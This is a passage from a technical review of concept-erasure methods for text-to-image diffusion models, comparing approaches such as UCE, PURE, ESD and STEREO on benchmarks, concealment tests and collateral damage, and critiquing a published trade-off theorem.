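$$\Delta = T_1(\Delta) + T_2(\Delta) + T_3(\Delta) + T_4(\Delta)$$

The components differ in how they should respond to two kinds of change:

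| Component | If the image noise changes | If the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| $T_2$ | Stays the same | Changes |
| $T_3$ | Changes | Stays the same |
| $T_4$ | Changes | Changes |

The network learns this division by swapping codes between contrasts. Its encoder turns a contrast into four codes, one per component, and its decoder rebuilds the contrast from them. CoreUnlearn then computes a second contrast from the same prompt with different image noise. The codes for $T_1$ and $T_2$ shouldn't depend on that noise, so training penalises any change in either reconstruction when these codes are swapped between the two contrasts. A similar swap, using a prompt embedding with random noise added, trains the codes for $T_1$ and $T_3$ to stay the same when the prompt changes.

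CoreUnlearn always removes $T_2$, because whatever makes a picture show a horse should depend on the prompt and be present in every picture of a horse, regardless of layout. When Zhao and colleagues tested the alternatives, removing $T_2$ or $T_3$ preserved other concepts best, but removing $T_3$ left more of the target concept than removing $T_2$.

This rule separates the horse from incidental details of the picture, but probably not from a donkey. Heavy random noise can wipe out everything the prompt contributes, including four legs and hooves, so all of these features may count as sensitive to the prompt. Replacing "horse" with "donkey" would be more informative, because features the two animals share should then stay the same and fall outside $T_2$.

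Once the network can split contrasts, CoreUnlearn retrains the cross-attention weights. Let $d_j$ measure how far component $j$ has moved from its original value. The loss is

$$L = \lambda\,(d_1 + d_3 + d_4) - d_2$$

plus a term that keeps the model's response to the empty prompt unchanged. Training pushes $T_2$ away from its old value and holds the others in place. It normally stops once $d_2$ exceeds 3 percent of the length of the whole contrast, so "removal" is really a small push. That may be enough because guidance amplifies the change and it builds up over many denoising steps.

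For the main comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same empty-prompt term and let it change only attention weights:

| Method | Erased objects recognised | Other objects recognised | Erased styles recognised | Other styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.5% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| CoreUnlearn | 9.4% | 87.8% | 7.9% | 95.6% |
| Concept Ablation | 7.2% | 82.9% | 21.6% | 93.3% |
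| ESD | 15.2% | 83.8% | 7.0% | 94.3% |
| UCE | 1.9% | 76.8% | 9.1% | 89.5% |

CoreUnlearn preserves the most in both tests, although its lead over ESD is small for styles. The empty-prompt term may matter as much as the decomposition. Adding it to Concept Ablation raised accuracy on other objects from 75.7 to 82.9 percent and improved erasure. CoreUnlearn scores 4.9 points higher than that combination, with slightly weaker erasure.

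CoreUnlearn's default setting reduced nudity detections from 815 to 227, compared with 97 for UCE. Doubling the limit on $d_2$ reduced CoreUnlearn's count to 80.

### UCE solves for the new weights

In cross-attention, the keys $k = W_k c$ and values $v = W_v c$ are linear functions of the text embedding $c$. Changing the value that the model computes for one embedding is therefore a least-squares problem, which a formula can solve without training. Researchers call such edits closed-form.

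Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use this for UCE. The owner supplies a list $E$ of concepts to edit and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. UCE finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\|^2$$

For an artist, $v_i^*$ is the original model's output for an anchor such as "art". For nudity, it is the output for an empty prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives

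$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE applies the formula to the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer, which takes less than a minute. The contrast here is the difference between the target's text embedding and the anchor's.

The second sum greatly reduces how much an edit changes neighbouring concepts on the preserve list. TIME, an earlier closed-form method, had no such list and penalised every change to $W$ equally. Suppose the embeddings for "horse" and "donkey" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8. If TIME redirects "horse", the output for "donkey" moves 80 percent as far. With "donkey" on the preserve list, UCE can redirect "horse" and keep the output for "donkey" almost unchanged.

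Even without a preserve list, when UCE erased an Imagenette class, the classifier recognised that class in an average of 2.6 percent of images and the other classes in 79.8 percent. Both results are better than ESD-u's. UCE also erased 100 artists at once, with 900 others on the preserve list, and ordinary images hardly deteriorated. At 500 artists, FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4.

UCE edits the model's response to particular text embeddings, so it may miss prompts that only imply the target. *CURE* (2025) also uses text embeddings, but it computes a subspace from several prompts and projects that subspace out of the weights.

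### PURE builds the edit from activations

PURE (Projection in U-Net Rendering for Erasure) keeps CURE's kind of projection but takes the subspaces from cross-attention activations. Moon and colleagues presented it at the ICML conference in 2026, in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, and renamed it CASE in a later version. For each cross-attention layer, it works as follows:

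1. Write six short prompts for the target and six for each concept to retain.
2. Run each prompt from ten random starts for ten denoising steps, and average the layer's output over the image positions. This gives 600 vectors for the target.
3. Find the main directions among the target's vectors, enough to account for 95 percent of their total squared length. These span the forget subspace. The retained concepts' vectors give the retain subspace in the same way.
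4. Combine the two into one matrix and multiply the key and value weights by it.

If $P_F$ projects a vector onto the forget subspace and $P_R$ projects it onto the retain subspace, the matrix is

$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

First, $I - P_R$ removes the part of a vector that lies in the retain subspace. Then $P_F$ keeps the part of the remainder that belongs to the target, and $E$ subtracts it. A vector inside the retain subspace therefore passes through unchanged. PURE uses the retained concepts in place of a base prompt to cancel what the target shares with them.

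The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this protection weakens erasure. The retained direction is $(1, 0)$, the target's direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the target's activation is $(8, 6)$. The retained activation $(10, 0)$ doesn't change. For the target, $I - P_R$ leaves $(0, 6)$, whose projection onto the target's direction is about $(2.9, 2.2)$. Subtracting that projection from the target's activation gives $(5.1, 3.8)$, so 64 percent of the target remains. With one forget direction, the remaining share always equals the overlap, which is $0.8^2$ here. PURE can therefore erase a target thoroughly only if the target's direction overlaps little with the retained concepts.

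The projection makes sense for the value weights, because a layer's output is a weighted average of its values. It is harder to justify for the key weights, because keys determine where attention goes, and a direction found in the output may not mean the same thing in the keys. Moon and colleagues don't report a test that edits only the values.

### PURE's results on varied prompts

Moon and colleagues tested each edit on 10,000 prompts that place the target in many different sentences. They measured how often a detector found the target, and how often it found the nine other concepts in the same category when prompts asked for them:

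| Method | Styles: target | Styles: retained | Characters: target | Characters: retained | Celebrities: target | Celebrities: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| PURE | 20.7% | 60.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% | 10.2% | 60.7% |
| CURE | 42.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 58.3% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 37.2% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
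| ESD | 10.3% | 40.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% | 7.8% | 46.7% |

PURE comes closest to the unedited model on retained concepts and leaves far less of the target concept than CURE does. UCE and ESD remove characters and celebrities more thoroughly but also suppress many neighbouring concepts.

The clearest evidence for using activations comes from a comparison that changed only the source of the subspaces. The method left the target in 39.2 percent of pictures when the subspaces came from text embeddings and in 13.9 percent when they came from activations. Retention was almost equal, at 61.3 and 60.6 percent respectively. Activations also worked much better than text embeddings on Flux.

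These gains may not extend to prompts that leave out the target's name. The examples on the PURE project page vary the wording and setting but still include the word "Pikachu". The preservation results also cover only the nine concepts on the retain list, which PURE used to build its retain subspace. For nudity, where Moon and colleagues used no retain list, PURE cut detections from 37.7 to 1.6 percent, but the preservation score fell from 60.9 to 40.2 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for UCE.

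### Permanence, preservation and cost

All six methods change the weights, so a user can't switch the edit off the way they could with steering. But Kumari and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can train the target concept back in.

The methods differ more in how they treat retained concepts and in how much work they need:

| Method | Retained concepts in the objective | Training | Main settings |
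|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | None | 1,000 steps | Strength, layers, learning rate, steps |
| Concept Ablation | The anchor | About 100 steps, on 1,000 generated images | Anchor, learning rate, steps |
| SepME | The empty prompt and the other targets | Up to 1,000 steps, with early stopping | Stopping threshold, weight penalty, learning rate |
| CoreUnlearn | The empty prompt and three components of the target's contrast | Up to 500 steps for the splitting network and 100 for the model | Stopping limit, prompt noise, loss weights, learning rates |
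| UCE | Any the owner lists | None | Anchors and preserve list |
| PURE | Any the owner lists | None, but it generates images | Prompts, retain list, two thresholds |

UCE and PURE have a clear advantage when the model's owner knows which neighbouring concepts to preserve, because the owner can name them directly in a retain list. Choosing that list still takes judgment. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu without a retain list, Pikachu almost disappeared, but retention of other concepts dropped sharply.

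Training settings vary even for the same method. Gandikota and colleagues train ESD for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 steps at 0.0001. Two papers' ESD results may therefore come from rather different edits.

Deng and colleagues measured the computing time for erasing one concept, including their own weight-deletion method, FIA:

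| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| UCE | 0.017 |
| FIA | 0.024 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.085 |
| ESD | 0.117 |
| Concept Ablation | 24.7 |

UCE takes about one minute and ESD about seven. Deng and colleagues' figure for Concept Ablation seems atypical, because it is roughly 300 times the five minutes or so per concept that Kumari and colleagues report. Different hardware can't plausibly explain such a gap, so Deng and colleagues probably trained for much longer or counted other work. Otherwise, the methods differ by a few minutes per edit, and generating test images for several settings can easily take longer than the edit itself.

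## Testing whether the concept is gone

An edited model that no longer draws a horse on request may have lost its internal representation of a horse, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. Methods based on prompt contrasts need especially careful testing because their concept prompts nearly always name the target. If the contrast captured little more than the name, the edited model could still pass a test that uses similar prompts.

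### From the name to the racetrack

Harder tests move away from the name in stages:

| Kind of prompt | Example for "horse" | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Named | "a horse in a field" | The name no longer produces the picture |
| Paraphrased | "a large animal with hooves and a mane" | The edit covers other descriptions of the target |
| Implied | "a jockey at the racetrack" | The edit suppresses the horse itself, whichever words lead to it |

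Many evaluations use only the first kind of test. Testing with paraphrases can reveal edits that depend on one wording. For example, after Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's name, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. But an edit can also pass the paraphrase test by covering a larger group of words with similar text embeddings.

Wang and colleagues tested implied prompts on five targets: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They collected words that often accompany each target in captions from LAION, a large collection of web images, and wrote prompts that used those words without the target's name. CLIP then gave each picture one label from a list of 65 concepts. These are some of the averages:

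| Method | Target drawn when named | Target drawn when implied |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 58.7% |
| SEOT (edits the prompt's embedding) | 17.4% | 24.5% |
| SAeUron (four targets, without castles) | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| UCE | 19.4% | 10.5% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| SLD (steers away from the target during generation) | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With SEOT and SAeUron, the target appeared more often when the prompt only implied it than when the prompt named it, so those edits depend heavily on the name. STEREO and SLD suppressed the target under both kinds of prompt but badly degraded neighbour concepts.

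UCE's average of 10.5 percent is misleading because UCE must have leaked one target in about half of the pictures and the other four almost never. The standard deviation across the five targets was 23.4 percentage points, almost the largest possible for five rates with that average.

The unedited model's results also varied widely between targets, so a low score means little if implied prompts rarely produced the target in the first place. A pass can also be misleading if the edited model has stopped drawing jockeys and racetracks, so the test should check that the rest of the scene is still there.

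### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025) is a much larger test. It covers 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images).

A language model writes the prompts in two steps. It first lists attributes that could vary in a picture of the target, such as setting, action and accessories. It then combines up to three of them in a scene, for example Pikachu in the rain with a small umbrella. This gives about 10,000 prompts per target. Another 5,000 are translations into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and 1,000 are adversarial prompts designed to make the diffusion model generate the target again.

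The benchmark measures six things:

- how often the target still appears, and how good the pictures look
- how well pictures match their prompts, including everything in the prompt besides the target
- whether related concepts survive
- whether the edit works in other languages
- whether it resists adversarial prompts
- how much computation it needs

Specialised classifiers detect celebrities and unsafe content. For styles and characters, a vision-language model compares each picture from the edited model with three from the unedited model to check whether they show the same style or character. On pictures with known content, it recognised about 83 percent of both characters and styles, so the benchmark probably understates how often they remain after unlearning.

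Moon, Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This table gives the share of pictures that still showed the target for five of them:

| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |
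| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% |

Receler trains a small add-on module, and MACE combines such modules with a closed-form edit. Every method removed celebrities well, but none came close to removing unsafe content. One reason may be that a celebrity prompt contains the person's name, whereas a prompt for a violent scene can mention bombs, blood or a brawl without the word "violent". Moon, Lee and colleagues also suspect that the wide range of keywords makes unsafe content difficult to remove. The results for UCE, which edits the response to particular text embeddings, fit this explanation, since it almost eliminated celebrities but hardly affected unsafe content.

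Some edits also worked less well when the prompts were translated. Concept Ablation left celebrities in 2.2 percent of pictures from English prompts but 12.8 percent from translated ones. Names like Taylor Swift stay the same in all these languages, so the edit presumably depended partly on the English words around them. MACE roughly halved the rate of unsafe content for English prompts, but for translated prompts the rate was 35.4 percent, slightly higher than the unedited model's 32.2 percent. Some of the content detected as unsafe may be false alarms, because MACE's pictures in this category matched their prompts very badly.

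No method did best on every measure. Receler ranked first on removing targets, on prompts in other languages and on adversarial prompts, but last on keeping the other things mentioned in the prompt. UCE had the best average rank despite ranking second to last on removing targets, so average rank is a poor way to choose a method for an owner who mainly needs the target gone.

The benchmark's results cover ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation but not the methods that delete weights or steer activations. For those methods, the most widely reported evidence comes from the nudity test on I2P.

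### Nudity counts that don't compare

I2P partly tests how methods handle prompts that imply a concept without naming it. Wu and colleagues say this is why SPM, whose add-ons respond to the target's name, left 608 of 612 detections in their test. The steering and weight-deletion methods greatly reduced the counts, which suggests that their contrasts capture more of the concept of nudity than just the word "naked".

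The table combines results from Deng and colleagues, who developed FIA, Sun, Zhong and colleagues, who developed ActErase, and Wu and colleagues, who developed RASteer. Each number is a count of exposed body parts, and SD stands for Stable Diffusion:

| Method | FIA study, SD 1.4 | FIA study, SD 1.5 | ActErase study, SD 1.5 | RASteer study, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 718 | 665 | 612 |
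| FIA | 32 | 37 | – | – |
| ActErase | – | – | 6 | – |
| CASteer | – | – | – | 24 |
| RASteer | – | – | – | 13 |
| ConceptPrune | 148 | 94 | 33 | – |
| ESD | 315 | 688 | 123 | 113 or 274 |
| UCE | 182 | 200 | 182 | 130 |
| SPM | 229 | 148 | – | 608 |

The table's counts don't support ranking ActErase first, RASteer second, CASteer third and FIA fourth, because one method's count can vary between studies by much more than these four differ from each other. In the other rows, ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 left 688 detections in one study and 123 in another, and ConceptPrune left 94 and 33. SAeUron left 18 in its own paper and 372 in Wu and colleagues' test.

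Differences in baseline settings are the most likely cause of the largest gaps. Wu and colleagues ran both versions of ESD, with ESD-u leaving 113 detections and ESD-x leaving 274. The other two studies list only "ESD". The choice of version can't fully explain 688 detections, 96 percent of the unedited model's count, so the training settings probably differed too.

The detector's threshold also matters. Deng and colleagues count a body part only when NudeNet's confidence exceeds 0.6, while Sun, Zhong and colleagues don't state a threshold. The sampler may also differ, and changing it or the number of steps changes the pictures, even from the same starting noise. ActErase's experiments use DPM-Solver, with 50 steps according to the main text and 30 according to the appendix.

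Some figures may be reused rather than newly measured. The UCE results in the ActErase and FIA studies match for all eight body parts, although one table is for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other for 1.4. At least one study almost certainly took its UCE results from elsewhere.

Different random seeds can't explain a gap as large as the one between 123 and 688, but they matter when the counts are small. If detections were independent, a count of 13 would typically vary by about 4 and a count of 24 by about 5. So although Wu and colleagues tested RASteer and CASteer in the same way, RASteer's lead is only suggestive. Steering strength matters about as much as the seed. RASteer's count fell to 4 at $\beta = 3$ and rose to 16 at $\beta = 4$.

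The total also combines body parts that differ in how explicit they are. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 381 of the unedited model's 743 detections in the FIA study. FIA reduced detections of female breasts from 266 to 6, but detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 8. CASteer shows the same increase in Wu and colleagues' test. Counts this small could be detector errors, but the images are worth checking because a low total could hide a failure to remove the most explicit content.

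I2P is also a fairly mild test. Moon, Lee and colleagues report that in the dataset's original evaluation, NudeNet assigned a nudity probability above 50 percent to only 2.8 percent of the images. The unedited model produced unsafe content in 64.7 percent of images with their own prompts, compared with 33.9 percent with I2P.

Methods are safest to compare within a single column, and only if the same researchers ran them all. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared testing program for such comparisons. The program runs twelve methods, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and saves the full settings with every score. FIA, ActErase, CASteer and RASteer aren't among the twelve, but other researchers can add methods without changing the program's core.

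### When a good score means little

FIA's forget-success rate for artistic styles counts any fall in CLIP score as a success. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the average scores in the same table. UCE lowered the average from 42.10 to 31.89 but reportedly succeeded on only 44 percent of prompts. If scores didn't fall on the other prompts, they must have fallen by at least 23 points on average on those 44 percent. The success rate and the averages probably come from different calculations.

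Even a large fall in CLIP score doesn't show what disappeared. Sun, Zhong and colleagues make this point about their own nudity results. On the I2P prompts, STEREO's pictures averaged a CLIP score of 22.1 and ActErase's averaged 29.9, yet STEREO left 9 nudity detections and ActErase left 6. STEREO's lower score evidently reflects other changes to the pictures.

Classifiers can also miss a damaged target that a person would still recognise, such as a distorted parachute. Wu and colleagues found face-like remnants in some of RASteer's example pictures after erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark instructs its vision-language model to answer "yes" only when there is no doubt, and provides a separate answer for partial resemblance.

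A low recognition rate is more convincing when the pictures are otherwise normal. Researchers can check whether they are by having people look at a random sample, including pictures that the classifier marked as free of the target.

### Removed or only concealed

A model that passes all these tests may still contain the concept, and prompts may just no longer trigger it. Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, argued that common methods mostly break the link between prompt and concept. They had the original model do the first part of the denoising and the edited model do the rest. When the original model did the first quarter, ESD-x still produced Van Gogh's style and Concept Ablation still produced dragons in the style of the artist Greg Rutkowski. With a third method, SDD, nudity did not return in their example.

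This evidence is weaker than it looks because the latent may already contain a rough version of the target after a quarter of the denoising process, so the edited model only has to sharpen it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, later ran a more informative version with seven methods, ten objects and three styles. They handed over the picture after only 5 or 10 of 50 steps and measured how often a classifier recognised the target:

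| Method | Named prompt, edited model alone | Original model does 5 steps | Original model does 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on pictures of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

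All six look successful when the prompt names the target, but they behave very differently when they start from a partly generated picture. The low scores for gradient ascent also show that a head start of ten steps doesn't guarantee that the target will appear, which at least partly answers the objection to the earlier test.

Lu and colleagues conclude that erasure takes two broad forms. ESD and UCE mainly redirect the model away from the target, while gradient ascent and task vectors make the target itself less likely but do more damage to other concepts. The division isn't sharp, because STEREO resisted most of their tests but often finished the target after ten steps, and the task-vector model could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Extensive prompt searches also still recover erased concepts from many edited models.

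Sharma and colleagues' claim that the concept is only concealed therefore fits ESD and UCE well, but not every method. It applies to steering by design, since CASteer and RASteer leave the weights unchanged. It is less clear whether it applies to ConceptPrune and FIA. They delete weights for every prompt, which might make the target harder to draw even with a head start, but Lu and colleagues tested neither method.

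## Testing what else was lost, and the limit set by overlapping concepts

Edits that remove a target concept most thoroughly also tend to damage other concepts, and the usual tests can miss most of that damage. Finding it requires testing the concepts whose activations lie closest to the target's, because these are the most likely to be affected.

### Why the usual tests miss the damage

A model can lose one concept with almost no change in its COCO scores. If one caption in 200 mentions a donkey, and an edit lowers the CLIP score of those pictures from 31 to 21, the average over all captions falls by only 0.05, too small a drop to notice.

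Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) present TRUST, a method that seems to do almost no damage on this test, in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*. Erasing nudity with it changed FID on COCO by 0.016 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 30.95. But when they erased "dog" with a version of TRUST that lacked its usual protection for other concepts, their example pictures of cats got worse too, while those of mountains and rocks looked as good as before.

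A test on mountains and rocks would have found nothing wrong, because tests on unrelated classes tend to miss damage to concepts close to the target. Wang and colleagues tested CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser), which adds small trained gates to the attention layers. On average, the model kept 99.6 percent of its accuracy on unrelated concepts such as cactus and jellyfish, but only 71.9 percent on neighbours of the target. For the same reason, the Imagenette test did not detect that ConceptPrune had removed the dog breeds.

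### Choosing neighbours by their activations

People can guess which concepts are related, but the model may group them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore start with ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls for each target, then compare their activations:

1. Put every concept into the same 50 sentences, so that the prompts differ only in the concept's name, and generate a picture from each.
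2. At step 25 of 50, record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net and average it over image positions. This gives 50 vectors per concept.
3. Average each concept's vectors, and compute the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the averages for every pair of concepts.
4. Keep the candidates whose distance from the target is in the lowest quarter of all these distances.

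In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this produced the following neighbours. The last column is the estimated overlap between the target and its neighbours.

| Target | Neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0.27 |
| Cat | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 0.77 |
| Horse | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 0.81 |
| Bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 0.82 |
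| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 0.89 |

Many of these neighbours are examples of the target concept. Mares, stallions and foals are horses, and all five neighbours of "dog" are dogs. An owner who wants the model to stop drawing dogs presumably wants it to stop drawing labradors too, so it would be a mistake to count their loss as damage. Donkeys and zebras are more useful test cases when the target is "horse". Similar activations can suggest which concepts to test, but the owner still has to decide which ones to keep.

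### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues call the overlap the entanglement coefficient, $\kappa$. A concept's region is the set of activations that the model produces for prompts whose pictures show that concept. They widen every region by a distance $\rho$, then define

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

where $R_u$ is the target's widened region, $R_c$ is the widened region of another concept $c$, and vol means volume. So $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if they occupy none of it and 1 if they occupy all of it.

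Nobody can compute these volumes directly in a space with over a thousand dimensions, so Wang and colleagues count samples instead. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between pairs of the target's activations. A horse activation counts as shared if an activation from a neighbouring concept lies within that distance. They found that 81 percent of horse activations were shared.

Some neighbours contribute much more to this figure than others. Mares alone cover 78 percent of the horse activations, ponies 72 percent and stallions 66 percent, compared with 41 percent for donkeys, 30 percent for zebras and 22 percent for mules. For an owner who wants to remove every horse but keep donkeys, zebras and mules, the relevant overlap is therefore between 41 and 81 percent.

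The estimate also depends on the layer and step at which it is measured. For castles it is 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40, and across six layers at step 25 it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39. The ranking of the targets is more stable. The variation matters for ConceptPrune and FIA because they choose weights using the first ten steps, and at step 10 castles overlap with their neighbours almost as much as cats do (0.77 compared with 0.81).

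Some of the published figures don't fit the description of the method. With 50 samples per target, the share must be a multiple of 0.02, so values such as 0.27 and 0.81 must come from more samples or from averaging several runs. Wang and colleagues also report that the estimate for castles stays at 0.27 when a stricter cutoff leaves only one neighbour. It should have fallen to 0.12 or less, because no single neighbour covers more than 12 percent of the castle activations.

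### A lower bound on the damage

Wang and colleagues use $\kappa$ in a theorem about how much damage an edit must do:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- $\gamma$ is the collateral displacement, the average distance that the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.
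- $L$ limits how quickly pictures can change with activations. If an activation moves by one unit, the probability of drawing a given concept changes by at most $L$.

To estimate $L$, they compared hundreds of pairs of prompts on the unedited model. No pair required a value above 0.174.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse. After the edit, it may produce one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability falls by at least $1-\varepsilon$ and the activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 0.174$, this is about 5.5 units. Other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the horse's region, and their prompts that land there must move just as far. Averaged over all prompts for other concepts, the movement is therefore at least $5.5\kappa$ units, which is 4.4 for horses and 1.5 for castles.

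Wang and colleagues conclude that no method can combine perfect erasure with perfect preservation when $\kappa$ is above zero.

### Problems with the proof

The last step combines $\kappa$, a fraction of the horse's region, with $\gamma$, an average over prompts for everything except horses. The appendix connects them with an assumption called mass-volume regularity, which requires at least a fraction $\kappa$ of those prompts to land in the overlap.

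For horses, this would mean that 81 percent of all prompts about other things produce activations in the horse's region. This contradicts the figures Wang and colleagues report. Their test vocabulary has 64 concepts besides the horse. Seven of these are the horse's neighbours, and Wang and colleagues describe the overlap with the rest as negligible. Even if every prompt for those seven concepts landed in the horse's region, the share would be only 7 in 64, or about 11 percent. The share would be far smaller across everything the model can draw.

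A rough check with their measurements suggests the bound itself fails too. When STEREO, one of the methods they tested, erased horses, activations for pony, donkey and deer prompts moved by about 9.0 units on average, and those for castle and car prompts by 2.1. If activations for the seven neighbours moved by 9.0 and those for the other 57 concepts by 2.1, the overall average would be about 2.9. With STEREO's leakage of 7.5 percent as $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires an average of at least 4.3. The theorem could pass this check only if activations for the concepts they didn't measure moved much further than those for castles and cars.

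A separate bound for each neighbouring concept would avoid this problem. Let $s_n$ be the share of donkey prompts whose activations lie in the horse's region. If the rest of the proof holds, the average displacement for donkeys is at least $s_n(1-\varepsilon)/L$. This bound is also closer to what an owner wants to know, because an average over all other concepts hides the loss of donkeys, as a COCO score does.

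But the second step of the proof is doubtful even for a single neighbour. The minimum displacement follows from a drop in the probability of drawing a horse. A prompt for a donkey already had little or no probability of producing a horse, so that probability does not need to drop. Wang and colleagues extend the minimum to nearby activations by assuming that the edit moves similar activations by similar amounts. This may be true of many edits, but a method could use information from other layers or from the prompt to move the activations for a horse without moving those for a donkey.

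Widening the regions further weakens the conclusion. Suppose activations lie on a line, with horse activations between 0 and 10 and donkey activations between 10.5 and 20. With $\rho = 1$, the widened regions overlap and $\kappa$ is 0.125, although the two animals share no activations. An edit could move every activation below 10.25 without moving any donkey activation.

The minimum displacement for the target assumes that the picture can't change unless the activations at one chosen layer and step do. An edit that acts only on later layers in the last few steps could violate this. Wang and colleagues checked six retraining methods that erased horses, and all of them moved the target's activations by about 6 to 16 units on average, but this doesn't show that every method must. They left SEOT, which edits the prompt's embedding, out of a related measurement because its effect didn't register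 at the layer they used. If that is also true for prompts that name the target, SEOT is a counterexample, since it removed the target from 82.6 percent of pictures generated from those prompts.

The value of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to establish, because it must hold for every prompt and the experiments measure averages. If a single prompt reliably brings the horse back, $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero.

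Wang and colleagues offer one quantitative test of the theorem. They measured how far STEREO moved the activations for neighbour prompts and divided $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by that distance. If STEREO does only the minimum damage, the result should be the same for every target, and it varied by 7.8 percent. However, they took $\kappa$ from the middle of the U-Net and the distances from a later layer. At the later layer, $\kappa$ is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, and with these values the result for castles is more than three times the result for cats.

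The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason to expect a trade-off but doesn't prove that one is unavoidable, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues' results on implied prompts come from a larger experiment. They erased the same five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with thirteen methods. They report testing about 200 images for each kind of prompt. The exact numbers are 100 images from prompts that name the target, 100 to 235 from prompts that imply it, 50 for each candidate neighbour and 50 for each control.

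The erasure score is the share of pictures from named prompts that CLIP does not label as the target. Neighbour preservation is the accuracy on each neighbour after the edit divided by the accuracy before it, averaged over the neighbours. Control preservation is the same measure for unrelated concepts.

| Method | Target erased | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |
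| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |

None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90 percent on erasure and above 80 percent on neighbours. TRUST missed by only 3.6 points, so this result depends partly on the choice of thresholds. But regardless of the thresholds, the four methods in the table that erased the most all preserved neighbours less well than SEOT, ESD and UCE.

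STEREO did by far the most damage. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) designed it to resist prompts written to bring the target back. They first alternate between erasing the target and searching for a text embedding that restores it, saving the embeddings that work. They then return to the original model and retrain it once, pushing it away from the saved embeddings and towards an anchor concept.

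*STEREO* describes its method as "largely preserving utility", but *SuMa* reports that the method's resistance to attacks comes with lower image quality. An embedding that restores horses may also encode hooves, manes and long muzzles, so pushing the model away from it would also harm the model's ability to generate donkeys. Overlap doesn't explain all the damage, because even the unrelated controls kept only 27 percent of their accuracy after STEREO erased horses.

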